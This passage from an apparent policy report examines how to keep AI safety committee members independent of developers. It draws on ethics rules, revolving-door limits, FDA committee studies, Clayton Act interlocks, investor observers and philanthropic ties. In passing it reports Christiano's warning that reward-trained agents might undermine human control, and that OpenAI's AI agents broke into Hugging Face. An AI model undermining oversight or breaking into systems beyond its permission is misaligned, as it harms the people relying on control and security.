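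Members should still be allowed to hold diversified funds. If a developer makes up 2% of an index fund, a member with $1 million in the fund has $20,000 in the developer, and would lose $400 if the developer's shares fell by 2%. The fund would also hold shares in the developer's rivals, which might rise. But a member should have to sell any fund that invests only in AI companies, along with the individual shares.

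## Former employment, later employment and waivers for scarce experts

A candidate who sells their shares in a developer no longer has a financial interest in it, but may have worked there for years or may take a job there later. A statute can address both with cooling-off periods, one before a former employee joins the safety committee and another before a former committee member joins the developer.

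### Why past and future jobs matter

Former employees may feel loyal to the company that trained them, and may still be friends with the people whose launch they would delay. They may also have to judge their own work. Suppose a committee member once designed the test in which the new model gave 4 dangerous answers in 200. If a colleague argues that the test misses most of the danger, the member can't agree without admitting a mistake. The Financial Reporting Council, which maintains Britain's code for listed companies, warns of both problems. Its *Corporate Governance Code Guidance* (2024) lists emotional attachments and undue reliance on earlier decisions among the things that distort the judgment of well-intentioned leaders.

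Time weakens some of these effects more than others. Five years after leaving a fast-growing developer, a researcher may not know most of its staff. But they may stay proud of a training method they worked on for as long as the company uses it.

The prospect of a job at the developer may influence a member more than a past job there, because the member's vote can still affect it. Suppose a member would earn $3 million more over four years at the developer than anywhere else, and believes that voting for a six-week delay would cut the chance of an offer from 30% to 20%. The vote would then cost the member $300,000 on average, as much as a generous yearly committee fee. This incentive can exist even if the developer has never mentioned a job. Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors* says that federal ethics law regulates "the gravitational pull of private sector employment" but cannot prohibit it.

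The prospect of a later job with a developer may sometimes be harmless. Some members would never want to work for one, and a developer that wants to find its own flaws might prefer to hire a strict member over a lenient one. But a member who doesn't know which kind of developer they face will probably be lenient to protect their job prospects.

### Federal rules on former employers

American officials often come from the industries they oversee, so the executive branch has detailed rules on former employers. The main rule, described in the Office of Government Ethics' *Personal and business relationships* (2025), applies for a year after an official leaves an employer. If the former employer is a party to a specific matter during that year, such as a contract or an investigation, the official must consider whether a reasonable person who knew the facts would question their impartiality. If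 so, the official must stay out of the matter unless the agency authorizes them to take part. The rule also covers officials who served an organization as consultants, directors or trustees.

In one of the rule's examples, a vice president of an electronics company resigns to take a purchasing job at the Federal Aviation Administration. He has cut every financial tie with the company, but should still not work on a contract that has the company as a subcontractor. In another example, a Defense Department employee leads the testing of a jet engine made by a division that his lifelong best friend runs. Friendship is not on the rule's list of ties, but the employee could reasonably conclude that he should step aside from the testing.

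An agency can authorize an official to take part in a matter if the government's need for that person outweighs the doubt about impartiality. It may consider how sensitive the matter is, how much discretion the official would have, and how hard it would be to reassign the work. A new employee of the Securities and Exchange Commission probably could not work on an insider trading investigation of the brokerage he has just left, but might review one of its routine filings. A tax official whose child takes a junior management job at a company under audit might be allowed to finish the audit if it is nearly done and nobody else knows the case. Developers would probably argue similarly that many safety committee members should be allowed to take part because nobody else knows enough.

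The rule also makes an official's reputation for honesty irrelevant. A safety statute should do the same, because whoever appoints a member will almost always believe the member is honest.

A safety committee member who had to be recused from matters involving the developer for a year would have no work to do, so a statute could just as well delay the appointment for that year.

A separate rule in the eCFR requires officials to stay out of a former employer's matters for two years after receiving certain payments from it worth more than $10,000. A payment counts if the employer decided on it after learning that the person might join the government, and if it did not come from an established program. For example, if a company gives a departing vice president its normal severance pay plus $50,000 for becoming an ambassador, only the $50,000 counts. The rule guards against officials favoring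 a former employer out of gratitude, and against employers paying in advance for favors. The head of the agency can waive it in writing if the payment is too small to raise reasonable doubts about the official's impartiality.

AI developers could make far larger gifts of this kind. A developer might let a departing researcher keep $5 million of unvested shares because the researcher was joining its safety committee. The researcher could satisfy a divestment rule by selling the shares the next day, but would still have the $5 million that the developer had chosen to give them.

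### Limits after leaving office

Section 207 of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* restricts what officials do after they leave the government. Former officials may never try to influence the government on someone else's behalf in a specific case they worked on personally and substantially. The ban lasts two years for cases that were only under their responsibility in their last year. Senior officials also may not lobby their old agency on any matter for one year, and the most senior, such as the vice president, face a broader two-year ban.

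The federal guide *18 U.S.C. § 207* points out that none of these restrictions stops anyone from taking a job. Under section 207 alone, an official could oversee a company on Friday and start work there on Monday. The section protects the government from former officials who exploit their friendships and inside knowledge. A similar rule would stop a former committee member, now at the developer, from pressing old colleagues to approve a model, but it would do little about the temptation to please the developer before leaving. To address that temptation, a statute needs to ban members from taking the job itself for a time, much as auditors must wait about a year before taking a senior finance post at a client.

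Officials must also stay out of matters that affect a prospective employer once they start seeking a job there, even before negotiations begin. Those who file public financial reports must disclose negotiations in writing within three business days, according to the eCFR. A safety committee member could report job talks to a regulator on the same schedule. Neither duty applies to a member who hopes for an offer but has told nobody.

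Under Section 207, the Office of Government Ethics can waive the one-year lobbying ban for some senior positions if the ban would make qualified people unduly hard to recruit and waiving it would not create a risk of undue influence. The waiver applies to a position or a category of positions, so an agency can settle whether the ban will apply before it has a candidate in mind.

### The UK Corporate Governance Code

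Britain's code for listed companies, as reproduced in White & Case's *Comparison of 2018 UK Corporate Governance Code and 2024 UK Corporate Governance* (2024), treats a director's independence as doubtful if they worked for the company or its group in the last five years. The period is three years under the American exchange rules, and also three years under the British code for a material business relationship. The longer period for employees makes sense if loyalty and friendship continue after a contract ends.

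The code also questions the independence of directors who have served for more than nine years, since they may have grown close to management.

British companies can depart from these tests. A board may still call a former employee independent if it clearly explains why, and the FRC says the explanation should be cogent and well justified in the company's circumstances. Directors who aren't independent may also serve. The Institute of Directors' *Governance Explainer Director Independence* says only that they should be in the minority. This flexibility would help a developer that needs a recent employee's knowledge. But it relies on shareholders to challenge a weak explanation, and they can vote against the directors who wrote it. The public can't vote against members of a safety committee, so a regulator would have to judge the explanation.

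### Paul Christiano joins OpenAI's committee

From 2017 to 2021, Paul Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He did foundational work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgments of their answers. He then founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and was a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust until 2024.

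In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's commercial arm, announced that Christiano would join its board and its Safety and Security Committee. He also became a non-voting observer on the commercial company's board. The announcement describes him as a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) refers to that job in the past tense, but the announcement says that as a government adviser he "will recuse himself from all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model evaluations", which he would need to do only if he still held the job.

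Section 208, the federal conflict-of-interest law, probably required Christiano to avoid matters involving OpenAI because he was joining its board. Avoiding all model evaluations goes further, which is sensible because an unfavorable report on a rival's model could help OpenAI. But it also means the center can no longer use him to evaluate frontier models, which he had worked on there.

The announcement lists no recusals from his work at OpenAI. His government post could also affect his independence there, for example if the committee had to decide how far to trust a test his colleagues at the center had run.

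Christiano's past employment has not kept him from criticizing the industry. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that AI companies, including OpenAI, were not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular. He also warned that training agents to maximize reward, which is related to methods he helped develop, might lead them to undermine human control. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that two months later Christiano, speaking as a private citizen, said developers should stop improving their training algorithms for now because their security was too weak to prevent theft.

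These statements count against the idea that a former employee must be tame, although they don't reveal how he votes on a release.

### Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar leaves Anthropic's trust

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, moved in the other direction, from trustee to executive. He became a trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust in January 2026, according to Anthropic (2026). On August 4, Anthropic named him its first chief global affairs officer, in charge of policy and government relations. He reports to the company's president, Daniela Amodei, according to Dastin's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*.

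Cuéllar had been a trustee for just over six months. He stepped down from the trust to take the job, and Anthropic mentioned no waiting period in its announcement. He was to leave two posts at Stanford University on August 10, according to Social Science Space's *Cuéllar Leaving Newly Begun Post at CASBS for Global Policy Role* (2026).

No public evidence shows that the prospect of a job affected his work as a trustee, and it is not publicly known when the two sides began to discuss the job. He may well not have expected it when he joined the trust, since he was then planning to move to Stanford in July, and he did so. The chair of the research center he had just begun to lead there called his departure a surprise. His new post is also in policy, and he has long experience of government.

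Outsiders can't tell whether a trustee was already thinking about a job at the company when he helped oversee it. A waiting period would spare them from guessing and protect the trustee from suspicion.

The table applies each rule to the two moves as if it had covered them.

| Rule | Christiano joining OpenAI's committee | Cuéllar joining Anthropic's management |
|---|---|---|
| Federal rule on former employers: one year | Met | Does not cover a later job |
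| Exchange rules on former employees: three years | Met | Does not cover a later job |
| UK code on former employees: five years | Met if he left OpenAI before September 2021 | Does not cover a later job |
| Auditors' wait before a senior finance post: about one year | Does not cover joining an overseer | Not met |
| Section 207: limits on lobbying former colleagues | Does not cover joining an overseer | Job allowed, but contact with the trust restricted |

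Most of these rules concern what a person did before an appointment, so they would have applied to Christiano's move but not to Cuéllar's. They would apply to Cuéllar only if he later left Anthropic and wanted to return to the trust. Christiano's time as an Anthropic trustee would not have counted under the exchange rules even if it had been recent, because those rules cover only ties to the company he was joining.

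### Drug advisory committees

The best evidence on experts with industry ties comes from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose committees of outside experts vote on questions about new drugs. Many leading specialists have consulted for drug companies, much as many AI experts have worked for developers. But the FDA chooses the members and doesn't have to follow their advice, so these committees differ from a safety committee that a developer appoints and that can stop a release.

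In *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014), Genevieve Pham-Kanter examined the votes of nearly 1,400 members between 1997 and 2011. Members with no financial ties had about an even chance of voting for the company seeking approval for its drug. The chance was a little under two in three for members with ties to that company alone, and more than four in five for those who served on an advisory board for that company and none of its competitors. But members with ties to both the company and its competitors voted much like members with no ties.

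One explanation is that an expert who works for many companies has little reason to please any one of them. Another is that a company asks experts onto its advisory board because they already like its drug. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, and a vote in favor may also have been correct. Still, the finding suggests to a drafter that a researcher who has tested models for five developers is a safer choice than one who has worked only for the developer under review.

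That lesson may not fully apply to AI developers. A new drug often takes sales from a competitor's drug, so ties to both companies create opposing biases. AI developers compete too, but they may all want committees to accept a certain level of danger, and an expert with ties to all of them could share that view.

Committee members can also receive payments after they vote. In a 2018 investigation for *Science*, the journalist Charles Piller followed about a hundred physicians who had served on FDA committees. More than a third later received over $10,000 in payments or research support from the makers of drugs their committees had endorsed, or from competitors. Companies pay prominent specialists anyway, so this does not show that anyone had promised a reward, but it does mean that a check for conflicts on the day of the vote can miss much of the money.

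Choosing people from outside the profession does not solve the problem either. FDA committees include patient and consumer representatives, who seldom have direct financial ties to drug companies. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, studied 234 voting meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38% of the meetings, at least one of these representatives was active in an advocacy group that drug companies funded. At about 11% of meetings, the funders included the company whose drug was under review. They did not test whether these ties changed any votes. They probably undercounted the ties, because they assumed that a group had no drug company donors in any year for which they found no donor list.

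### How the FDA grants waivers

In 2006, *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* reported that the FDA granted waivers to experts with conflicts of interest on either of two grounds, that the financial interest was too small to be likely to affect the member's work or that the agency's need for the member outweighed the conflict. The second ground matters most where experts are scarce, but it is also easier to abuse, since an agency can nearly always say that it needs the person it has picked.

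Congress has tried to control waivers for financial conflicts by requiring the FDA to publish them, along with the type and size of each interest and the reasons for each decision (21 U.S.C. 379d-1). Congress also limited the number of waivers in 2007, then dropped the limit in 2012 amid concern that the FDA could not fill its committees.

Public disclosure has a large gap. A member who is active in an organization that receives money from the drug's maker may have no financial conflict under the criminal law but still appear partial. The FDA can let such a member take part under the same federal rule that covers former employers. According to Kanter and Mankowitz, it grants these permissions at 27% of meetings and has never published one. They add that the section of the disclosure form for such ties, titled "Other Involvements", takes up about 2% of the form and does not explicitly mention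 organizations. A member could easily leave out such a tie by accident.

A safety statute could avoid this by requiring every waiver to be published, whatever kind of tie it excuses. It could also require members to list each former employer and each organization in which they are active.

### Keeping experts without giving up independence

The bluntest option is to exclude people with recent ties. This excludes fewer experts if the look-back period covers only the developer under review. A researcher who left OpenAI last year could not sit on OpenAI's committee, but could advise a university, a regulator or perhaps another developer's committee. In that last role, the researcher might still be loyal to a rival of the company they oversee. Because there are only a few frontier developers, a rule that excluded recent employees of all of them would remove many of the people who have run dangerous-capability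 tests themselves.

A waiting period before former members can work for the developer doesn't shrink the pool in the same way, because it excludes nobody from serving. A statute could require that former members be paid during the wait, so that it doesn't deter people in mid-career. Paying a former member $300,000 for a one-year wait, from a fund that the developer does not control, would cost the equivalent of 0.06% of a developer's revenue if that revenue were $500 million. The ban should cover consulting as well as employment, or the developer could hire the former member as an adviser. It should also bind the developer, which is easier to fine than a person looking for work. California generally refuses to enforce contracts that stop people from taking a job, so a wait that exists only in a member's contract may not hold up there.

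Recusal works well for narrow conflicts. A former employee could sit out the review of a filter they had built, or a vote held while they were discussing a job with the developer. But on a small committee, each recusal can change the result. If one of five members steps aside and the others split two against two, the statute has to specify whether the model can be released. Treating a tie as a refusal would at least prevent a developer from gaining by opening job talks with its strictest critic.

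A published waiver is more useful when someone's knowledge is needed throughout a review. The regulator should grant it for a fixed time, after checking whether anyone without a tie to the developer could do the work. The statute might also limit a committee of five to one such member. Publishing the waiver lets other members and the public judge the person's arguments with the tie in mind, though it does not make the person impartial.

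The committee could also use experts with close ties as non-voting advisers. This suits a recent employee who knows how the tests work but whom every look-back period would otherwise exclude. However, advisers can still influence the decision without a vote. Kanter and Mankowitz note that the FDA says a member's main impact is their "contribution to the discussion", and a retired judge on the committee may follow the one person in the room who understands the test. The committee could reduce this risk by choosing its own advisers, hearing from at least two who have worked for different employers, and asking them to leave before it votes.

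## Investor representatives, board observers and shared directors

A person who owns no shares in a developer and has never worked for it can still sit on its safety committee on behalf of an investor with billions of dollars at stake. Large investors often get a say in a company in return for their money, and their representatives will usually qualify as independent under a definition designed to exclude managers.

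### How an investor gains a voice

Some investors negotiate the right to elect a director. Until Anthropic went public, holders of its voting preferred stock, a type of share that start-ups usually sell to outside investors, elected one of its seven directors, Yasmin Razavi, according to loops.

One director on a board of seven seldom decides a vote, so investors also ask for consent rights, which let them block certain steps. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's charter, some matters needed the approval of either the investors' director or 61% of the board (five of seven directors). An unpublished agreement listed those matters, so outsiders could not tell whether they included anything that affects safety, such as the research budget. The version in force just before the listing was narrower, protecting existing holders against dilution if the company issued certain kinds of new stock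 without the approval of the investors' director.

Other investors settle for a board observer, who may attend board meetings and see the papers but has no vote. Observers can still speak, and the directors know which investor they represent. Unlike directors, observers usually owe the company no duty of loyalty, only the confidentiality they have promised by contract.

A supplier of chips or cloud computing can pressure a developer without a seat on its board, for instance by delaying a shipment. Some suppliers also invest in developers and compete with them. In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reported on three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. According to the FTC, the cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion in total, and each also develops its own AI models. Lina Khan, then the agency's chair,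 said in a press release that such partnerships can create lock-in and reveal sensitive information.

It is harder to prove that a supplier has abused its position. ChatGPT users sued Microsoft, claiming it had undermined OpenAI by forcing it to use only Microsoft's cloud, but a judge threw out their antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. A rule on committee membership can keep a supplier's own people from voting on a release, but it can't remove the supplier's leverage over management.

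### Why an investor's nominee passes

Suppose a partner in a venture fund joins the safety committee of a developer worth $1.5 trillion. The fund's 0.3% stake in the developer is worth $4.5 billion. The partner has never worked for the developer, takes no fee from it and has no relatives there, and so passes the stock exchanges' bright-line tests, which don't cover share ownership. The stricter rule for audit committees would not automatically exclude the partner either, since the stake is far below 10%.

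If a six-week delay took 2% off the developer's value, the fund would lose $90 million. Partners in venture funds commonly keep about 20% of the profits, so they could personally lose about $18 million. The partner would also have to explain the vote to colleagues.

### What section 8 of the Clayton Act bans

In the United States, Section 8 of the Clayton Act of 1914 forbids anyone to be a director or officer of two competing corporations at the same time, an arrangement called an interlock. Under *Title 15* of the U.S. Code, two companies count as competitors if an agreement between them to stop competing would break the antitrust laws. "Officer" means only someone the board elects or chooses, so the ban does not cover most employees.

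The interlock itself is illegal, even without proof that the shared director did any harm. Congress wanted to remove the opportunity for rivals to coordinate or exchange secrets.

The ban applies only if each company has more than $54,402,000 in capital, surplus and undivided profits, under the FTC's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 8 of the Clayton Act* (2026). It also has three exceptions based on competitive sales, meaning a company's yearly revenue from products that compete with the other company's. An interlock is legal if

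- either company's competitive sales are below $5,440,200,
- either company's competitive sales are below 2% of its own total sales, or
- both companies' competitive sales are below 4% of their own total sales.

These exceptions could matter a lot in AI. A technology company with $300 billion in revenue might sell $5 billion of AI models that compete directly with a developer's. That is only 1.7% of its sales, so the two companies could lawfully share a director. A new laboratory with billions of dollars in funding but no product on sale would also be exempt.

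If a change in circumstances, such as the two companies starting to compete, makes a lawful seat unlawful, the person may keep it for a year.

Section 8 also covers only directors and officers of corporations. A member of a safety committee that is separate from the board may be neither, so the ban might not stop a rival's chief executive from joining one.

### Microsoft's people at OpenAI

Reid Hoffman, a venture investor who co-founded LinkedIn, has been on Microsoft's board since 2017. He also served on OpenAI's board from March 2018 to March 2023, according to the *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). During those years, Microsoft became a major investor in OpenAI, and in 2022 Hoffman co-founded another AI developer, Inflection AI. In later interviews, he suggested that he was unhappy about resigning from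 OpenAI's board.

Microsoft gained an observer seat on OpenAI's board in November 2023, the month Sam Altman was dismissed and reinstated. Deannah Templeton, a Microsoft vice president, held the seat until Microsoft gave it up in July 2024. In November 2024 Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who ran a rival, xAI, added a claim to his lawsuit against OpenAI that Reid Hoffman's and Templeton's positions had both violated section 8 of the Clayton Act. His complaint said that Microsoft gave up the seat after antitrust regulators began to investigate, but the court found no concrete evidence that regulators' suspicions had prompted the resignations.

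Hoffman was a full director of both companies, so his case depended mainly on whether they competed and on the size of their competing sales. Templeton's case was harder because section 8 doesn't mention observers. The Department of Justice and FTC addressed this in their *Statement of Interest of the United States and Federal Trade Commission* (January 2025), without taking a position on the facts.

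They argued that a company can itself serve as a director through an agent. If Microsoft had sent Templeton to OpenAI's board as its agent, Microsoft would be the "person" serving two competitors, whether or not Templeton was a Microsoft officer. They added that a company can't avoid section 8's ban by calling its agent an observer. But they wrote only that an observer "may be" a director "in certain circumstances", such as when a company uses the seat to get into meetings it would otherwise be barred from.

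One argument for this reading is that an observer sees the same confidential papers as a director, and one purpose of section 8 is to stop rivals from sharing such information. The agencies had already acted on similar concerns. In December 2024, the Chinese technology company Tencent gave up its right to appoint directors or observers at the video game company Epic Games while under scrutiny from the Department of Justice.

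Board observers can't vote, and Congress left them out when it extended the ban to officers in 1990. Both facts weigh against applying the ban to them. The law firm BCLP's *Disconnecting Companies* describes the agencies as asking the court to expand the ban. Tencent's concession was not a court ruling, and the statute's wording seems to favor the critics, at least for an observer who isn't a disguised director.

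On March 4, 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the section 8 claim without settling the matter. She did so because Hoffman and Templeton had both left before Musk raised the claim, and he had no evidence that either would return. The agencies had warned that a resignation does not end the harm if a rival still holds sensitive information. The judge replied, in effect, that resigning after being sued doesn't end the case, but that a plaintiff must have a present or threatened injury when the claim begins.

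A safety statute that relied on private lawsuits would have the same gap, because an investor's representative could influence one release decision and leave before anyone sued. Giving a regulator the power to fine past breaches and order a new vote on the model would close that gap.

### Developments in 2026

On May 18, 2026, a jury rejected Musk's claim that OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit origins. It found that he had sued too late and did not rule on the merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The antitrust claims were left for a possible second phase. The judge said there was "a lot of competition" in the industry (Swift, 2026, *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims*). That makes it harder to show that OpenAI and Microsoft shut out rivals, but it wouldn't defeat a section 8 claim, which requires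 the two companies to be competitors.

*Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* (Swift and Wilts, 2026) reports that Musk won an order in July that could bring his antitrust claims back before the court. Whether an observer can count as a director under section 8 still appears unsettled.

The agencies have meanwhile enforced section 8 less often under the Trump administration but have not formally changed their policy, according to Davis Polk's *2026 HSR Act jurisdictional thresholds, filing fees and interlocking director thresholds announced* (2026). In September 2025, the FTC announced that three people had left the board of Sevita Health because they also served on a competitor's board, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *FTC Announces Revised Thresholds for HSR Filings and Interlocking Directorates*. Andrew Ferguson, who became FTC chair in 2025,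 had supported most of the agencies' filing in Musk's case but objected to a separate argument based on the FTC Act in his *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025).

### Anthropic's non-voting stock

Anthropic also limits its business partners' formal power through Class N stock, which, according to its prospectus, carries the same financial rights as ordinary Class A shares but generally no vote. Anthropic says the holders are "primarily strategic business partners", presumably including Amazon and Google. If a partner sells its Class N shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they generally turn into Class A shares, and the buyer can vote.

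Class N stock carries no vote, so a cloud company can't use it to elect directors. But a successful release benefits a partner with $10 billion of Class N stock as much as an investor with $10 billion of voting stock. The partner may also sell computing power to the developer. An independence test for safety committee members should therefore count every share with a right to profits, whether or not it carries a vote.

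### The case for investors' seats

Investors have good reasons to want a place on the board. Their money is at risk, and in a young company they may be the only outsiders powerful enough to challenge a founder. In Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI argued that experienced venture firms bring financial and management expertise, and are more useful when they can see confidential information. The judge thought this was a possible justification for OpenAI's dealings with its investors, but did not decide whether it was the real one. Developers also need enormous sums for computing power, and investors with no say might fund a less careful rival instead.

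But these are reasons for an investor to sit on the main board, where directors deal with budgets, strategy and executives' pay, not to vote on whether 4 dangerous answers in 200 are too many. If a delay would bankrupt the company, an investor can explain this to the safety committee as a witness and leave before the vote.

### A draft rule and its results

A legislature could disqualify anyone who

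- in the past three years held a director's or observer's seat at the developer that a particular investor or business partner had the right to fill;
- is a director, officer, partner or employee of an organization that owns at least 1% of the developer, or has at least 5% of its own investments in it;
- is a director, officer, partner or employee of a business whose yearly dealings with the developer exceed $100 million or 5% of the business's revenue; or
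- is a director, officer or employee of a rival developer.

A person who holds a seat that an investor has the right to fill is not independent, however small the investor's stake, because the investor has shown that it wants someone there. A test for shareholdings should consider how much of the investor's assets are in the developer, as well as what percentage of the developer it owns. A fund with $4.5 billion of its $6 billion in a developer worth $1.5 trillion owns only 0.3% of the company but has three quarters of its assets in it.

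The contract limits cover a customer that pays the developer $300 million a year and a testing firm that gets 30% of its income from the developer, but not a small software company that spends 2% of its revenue on the developer's models. Google, Microsoft and Amazon employ many researchers who could judge a safety test. Because only the rule on seats covers the previous three years, this draft would let a scientist who left Google last year serve at Anthropic.

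| Candidate | Section 8 | Draft rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffman while on both boards | Illegal if the companies competed and no exception applied | Disqualified |
| Templeton while an observer | Disputed | Disqualified |
| Partner in the $6 billion fund | Legal, unless the partner also serves a rival | Disqualified |
| Professor whose university has 1% of its $30 billion endowment in the developer | Legal | Allowed |
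| Director elected by Anthropic's trust, with no other ties | Legal | Allowed, if "investor" means a holder with a right to profits |

Anthropic's trust elects directors through a special class of stock, so a ban on directors elected by a particular shareholder would exclude the directors who are supposed to be independent of investors. The 1% test would cause a similar problem at OpenAI, because the OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in the commercial company and its own directors sit on the safety committee. The statute would need an exception for a controlling nonprofit, even though the foundation has more money to give away when OpenAI's value rises.

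### Observers at safety committee meetings

Investors and business partners should not be able to send observers to the safety committee's meetings or receive its papers. Members may speak less freely about a delay in front of someone whose employer would lose money from it. The papers would also show a rival what an unreleased model can do and where its safeguards fail.

If the committee sends the full test results to the main board, observers and investors' directors can read them there, even if observers are kept out of the committee itself. The committee could instead give the board its decision and a short explanation, and let only directors without investor ties see the details. The statute would have to provide for this explicitly, because directors normally have a legal right to see company records. The statute should not stop safety committee members from attending the commercial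 board as observers, since they are there to watch the company for the committee.

### Funds that own several rivals

A fund that owns shares in several developers has weaker reasons to oppose a delay at one of them than an investor who owns shares only in that one. Suppose a six-week delay costs a developer $30 billion in value and adds $15 billion to a rival's. An investor with 5% of the first developer loses $1.5 billion, but a fund with 5% of each loses half as much. The fund might even prefer both companies to race less. Economists disagree about how much shared ownership reduces competition in practice.

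A fund with stakes in two AI developers could lose on both if an alarming test result frightened investors away from AI altogether, so it might want the result kept quiet. Its staff could also carry information between the two companies. Some investors have funded both OpenAI and xAI. Altman told the court that certain investors with continuing access to OpenAI's confidential information would lose that access if they made non-passive investments in competitors.

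The draft rule would miss some of these funds. A fund with 3% of its money in each of three developers passes the 5% test at each one, although 9% of its money depends on frontier AI. The statute should apply the test to a fund's combined stakes in all the large developers. It could exempt broad index funds, whose managers don't choose the companies they hold.

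## Philanthropic funding, shared movements and strong beliefs

A foundation expects no profit from an AI developer, but it may care as much about a release as an investor does. A few foundations pay for much of the independent research on AI safety, and many people in that field know one another and agree that advanced AI could be catastrophic. A statute should address the funding, friendships and opinions separately, although critics often treat them as a single bias. This is because a statute can regulate grants more easily than friendships, and can hardly regulate opinions.

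### How money, networks and beliefs affect a vote

A member who needs a cautious foundation to renew a grant has a reason to favor delaying a release, but a safety-minded funder may also gain if the release goes ahead. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, supports the nonprofit Redwood Research. OpenAI brought in Redwood to investigate after OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Coefficient Giving's chief executive expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public, as Anthropic has since done. This is a projection, but a charity hoping for some of that money benefits when developers' shares rise, so its staff could have a financial reason to approve a release even if they fear AI.

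Networks influence members through friendship and reputation. A member whose friends all work on AI safety may lose those friends' respect by approving a model the friends think is dangerous. Holding up a friend's launch may be just as awkward for a member who has spent twenty years among founders and investors.

A member's beliefs can affect their vote even without the influence of a funder or friend. One member may fear that AI will escape human control and want every test repeated, while another expects AI to cure cancer and thinks a six-week delay would lead to more deaths. Yet beliefs like these don't reliably predict a vote. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* argues that the company's safety research depends on building frontier models, which commercial success helps to pay for. A member who accepts this argument may fear AI and still want Anthropic to release its model before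 a less careful rival does. A member who is enthusiastic about AI may prefer a delay to a disaster that turns the public against it.

A committee member's alarm about AI doesn't show that they are independent of the developers, who also warn about it. In PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), experts say the two companies appear to be using their warnings to win public favor and set the terms of their own safety rules.

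### Open Philanthropy's seat on OpenAI's board

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, mainly gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many effective altruists consider AI one of the greatest dangers to humanity.

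In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than the money. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for more research on alignment and on future policy problems.

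In this case the developer received money from the overseer's employer, which is the reverse of the usual dependence. Open Philanthropy wrote that it often hesitated to provide too large a share of an organization's funds, but was comfortable here because OpenAI had other large sources of money.

Karnofsky's personal ties could have made him lenient. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. It would have been hard for him to delay a model that his housemates had built. These ties would not have counted against his independence under the stock exchange tests, because the housemates were researchers and not executive officers.

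In 2021 the Amodeis and others founded Anthropic, and Karnofsky, by then married to Daniela Amodei, left OpenAI's board. His relationship with her, which had been a reason to go easy on OpenAI, was now a possible reason to favor its rival. A disclosure made only at his appointment would not have recorded this change.

Outsiders can't tell what difference the seat made. An anonymous commenter in the forum thread *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* notes that one director's effect is generally hard to establish.

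### Effective altruists at OpenAI and Anthropic

Karnofsky invited Helen Toner to replace him, according to the Wikipedia article *Helen Toner*. She was director of strategy at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank that Open Philanthropy had set up with a $55 million grant. When OpenAI (2021) announced her appointment, it mentioned her earlier work at Open Philanthropy, and its chairman, Greg Brockman, praised her thinking about AI's long-term risks. Her employer therefore depended on Open Philanthropy, she had former colleagues there, and she was known to be concerned about AI.

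Another director, Tasha McCauley, had been a trustee of a British charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. But membership of the movement can't by itself explain why the board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, because two of the four directors who voted to dismiss him, Ilya Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, were not known as effective altruists. D'Angelo was, however, on the board of Asana, the software company of Moskovitz, the movement's largest donor. An independence rule that covered only ties to charities would not have applied to this commercial tie.

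Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. One was Zach Robinson, then interim chief executive of Effective Ventures US, which ran several of the movement's projects. He later led the Centre for Effective Altruism. Christiano had advised Open Philanthropy, and Neil Buddy Shah had been a managing director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Karnofsky co-founded. None of them could profit from Anthropic's shares. Their shared outlook may have made them attentive to catastrophic risks, but also reluctant to confront a company whose leaders belonged to the same circle, though no public evidence shows either effect.

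The trust has since drawn its members from a wider circle. Anthropic says Robinson and Kanika Bahl, who runs a global health charity, had finished their terms by January 2026, and the trust has since added Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. The forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* reports that Jason Matheny, another early trustee, left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with policy work at the RAND Corporation, the research organization he led.

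### Disclosure on the UN's AI panel

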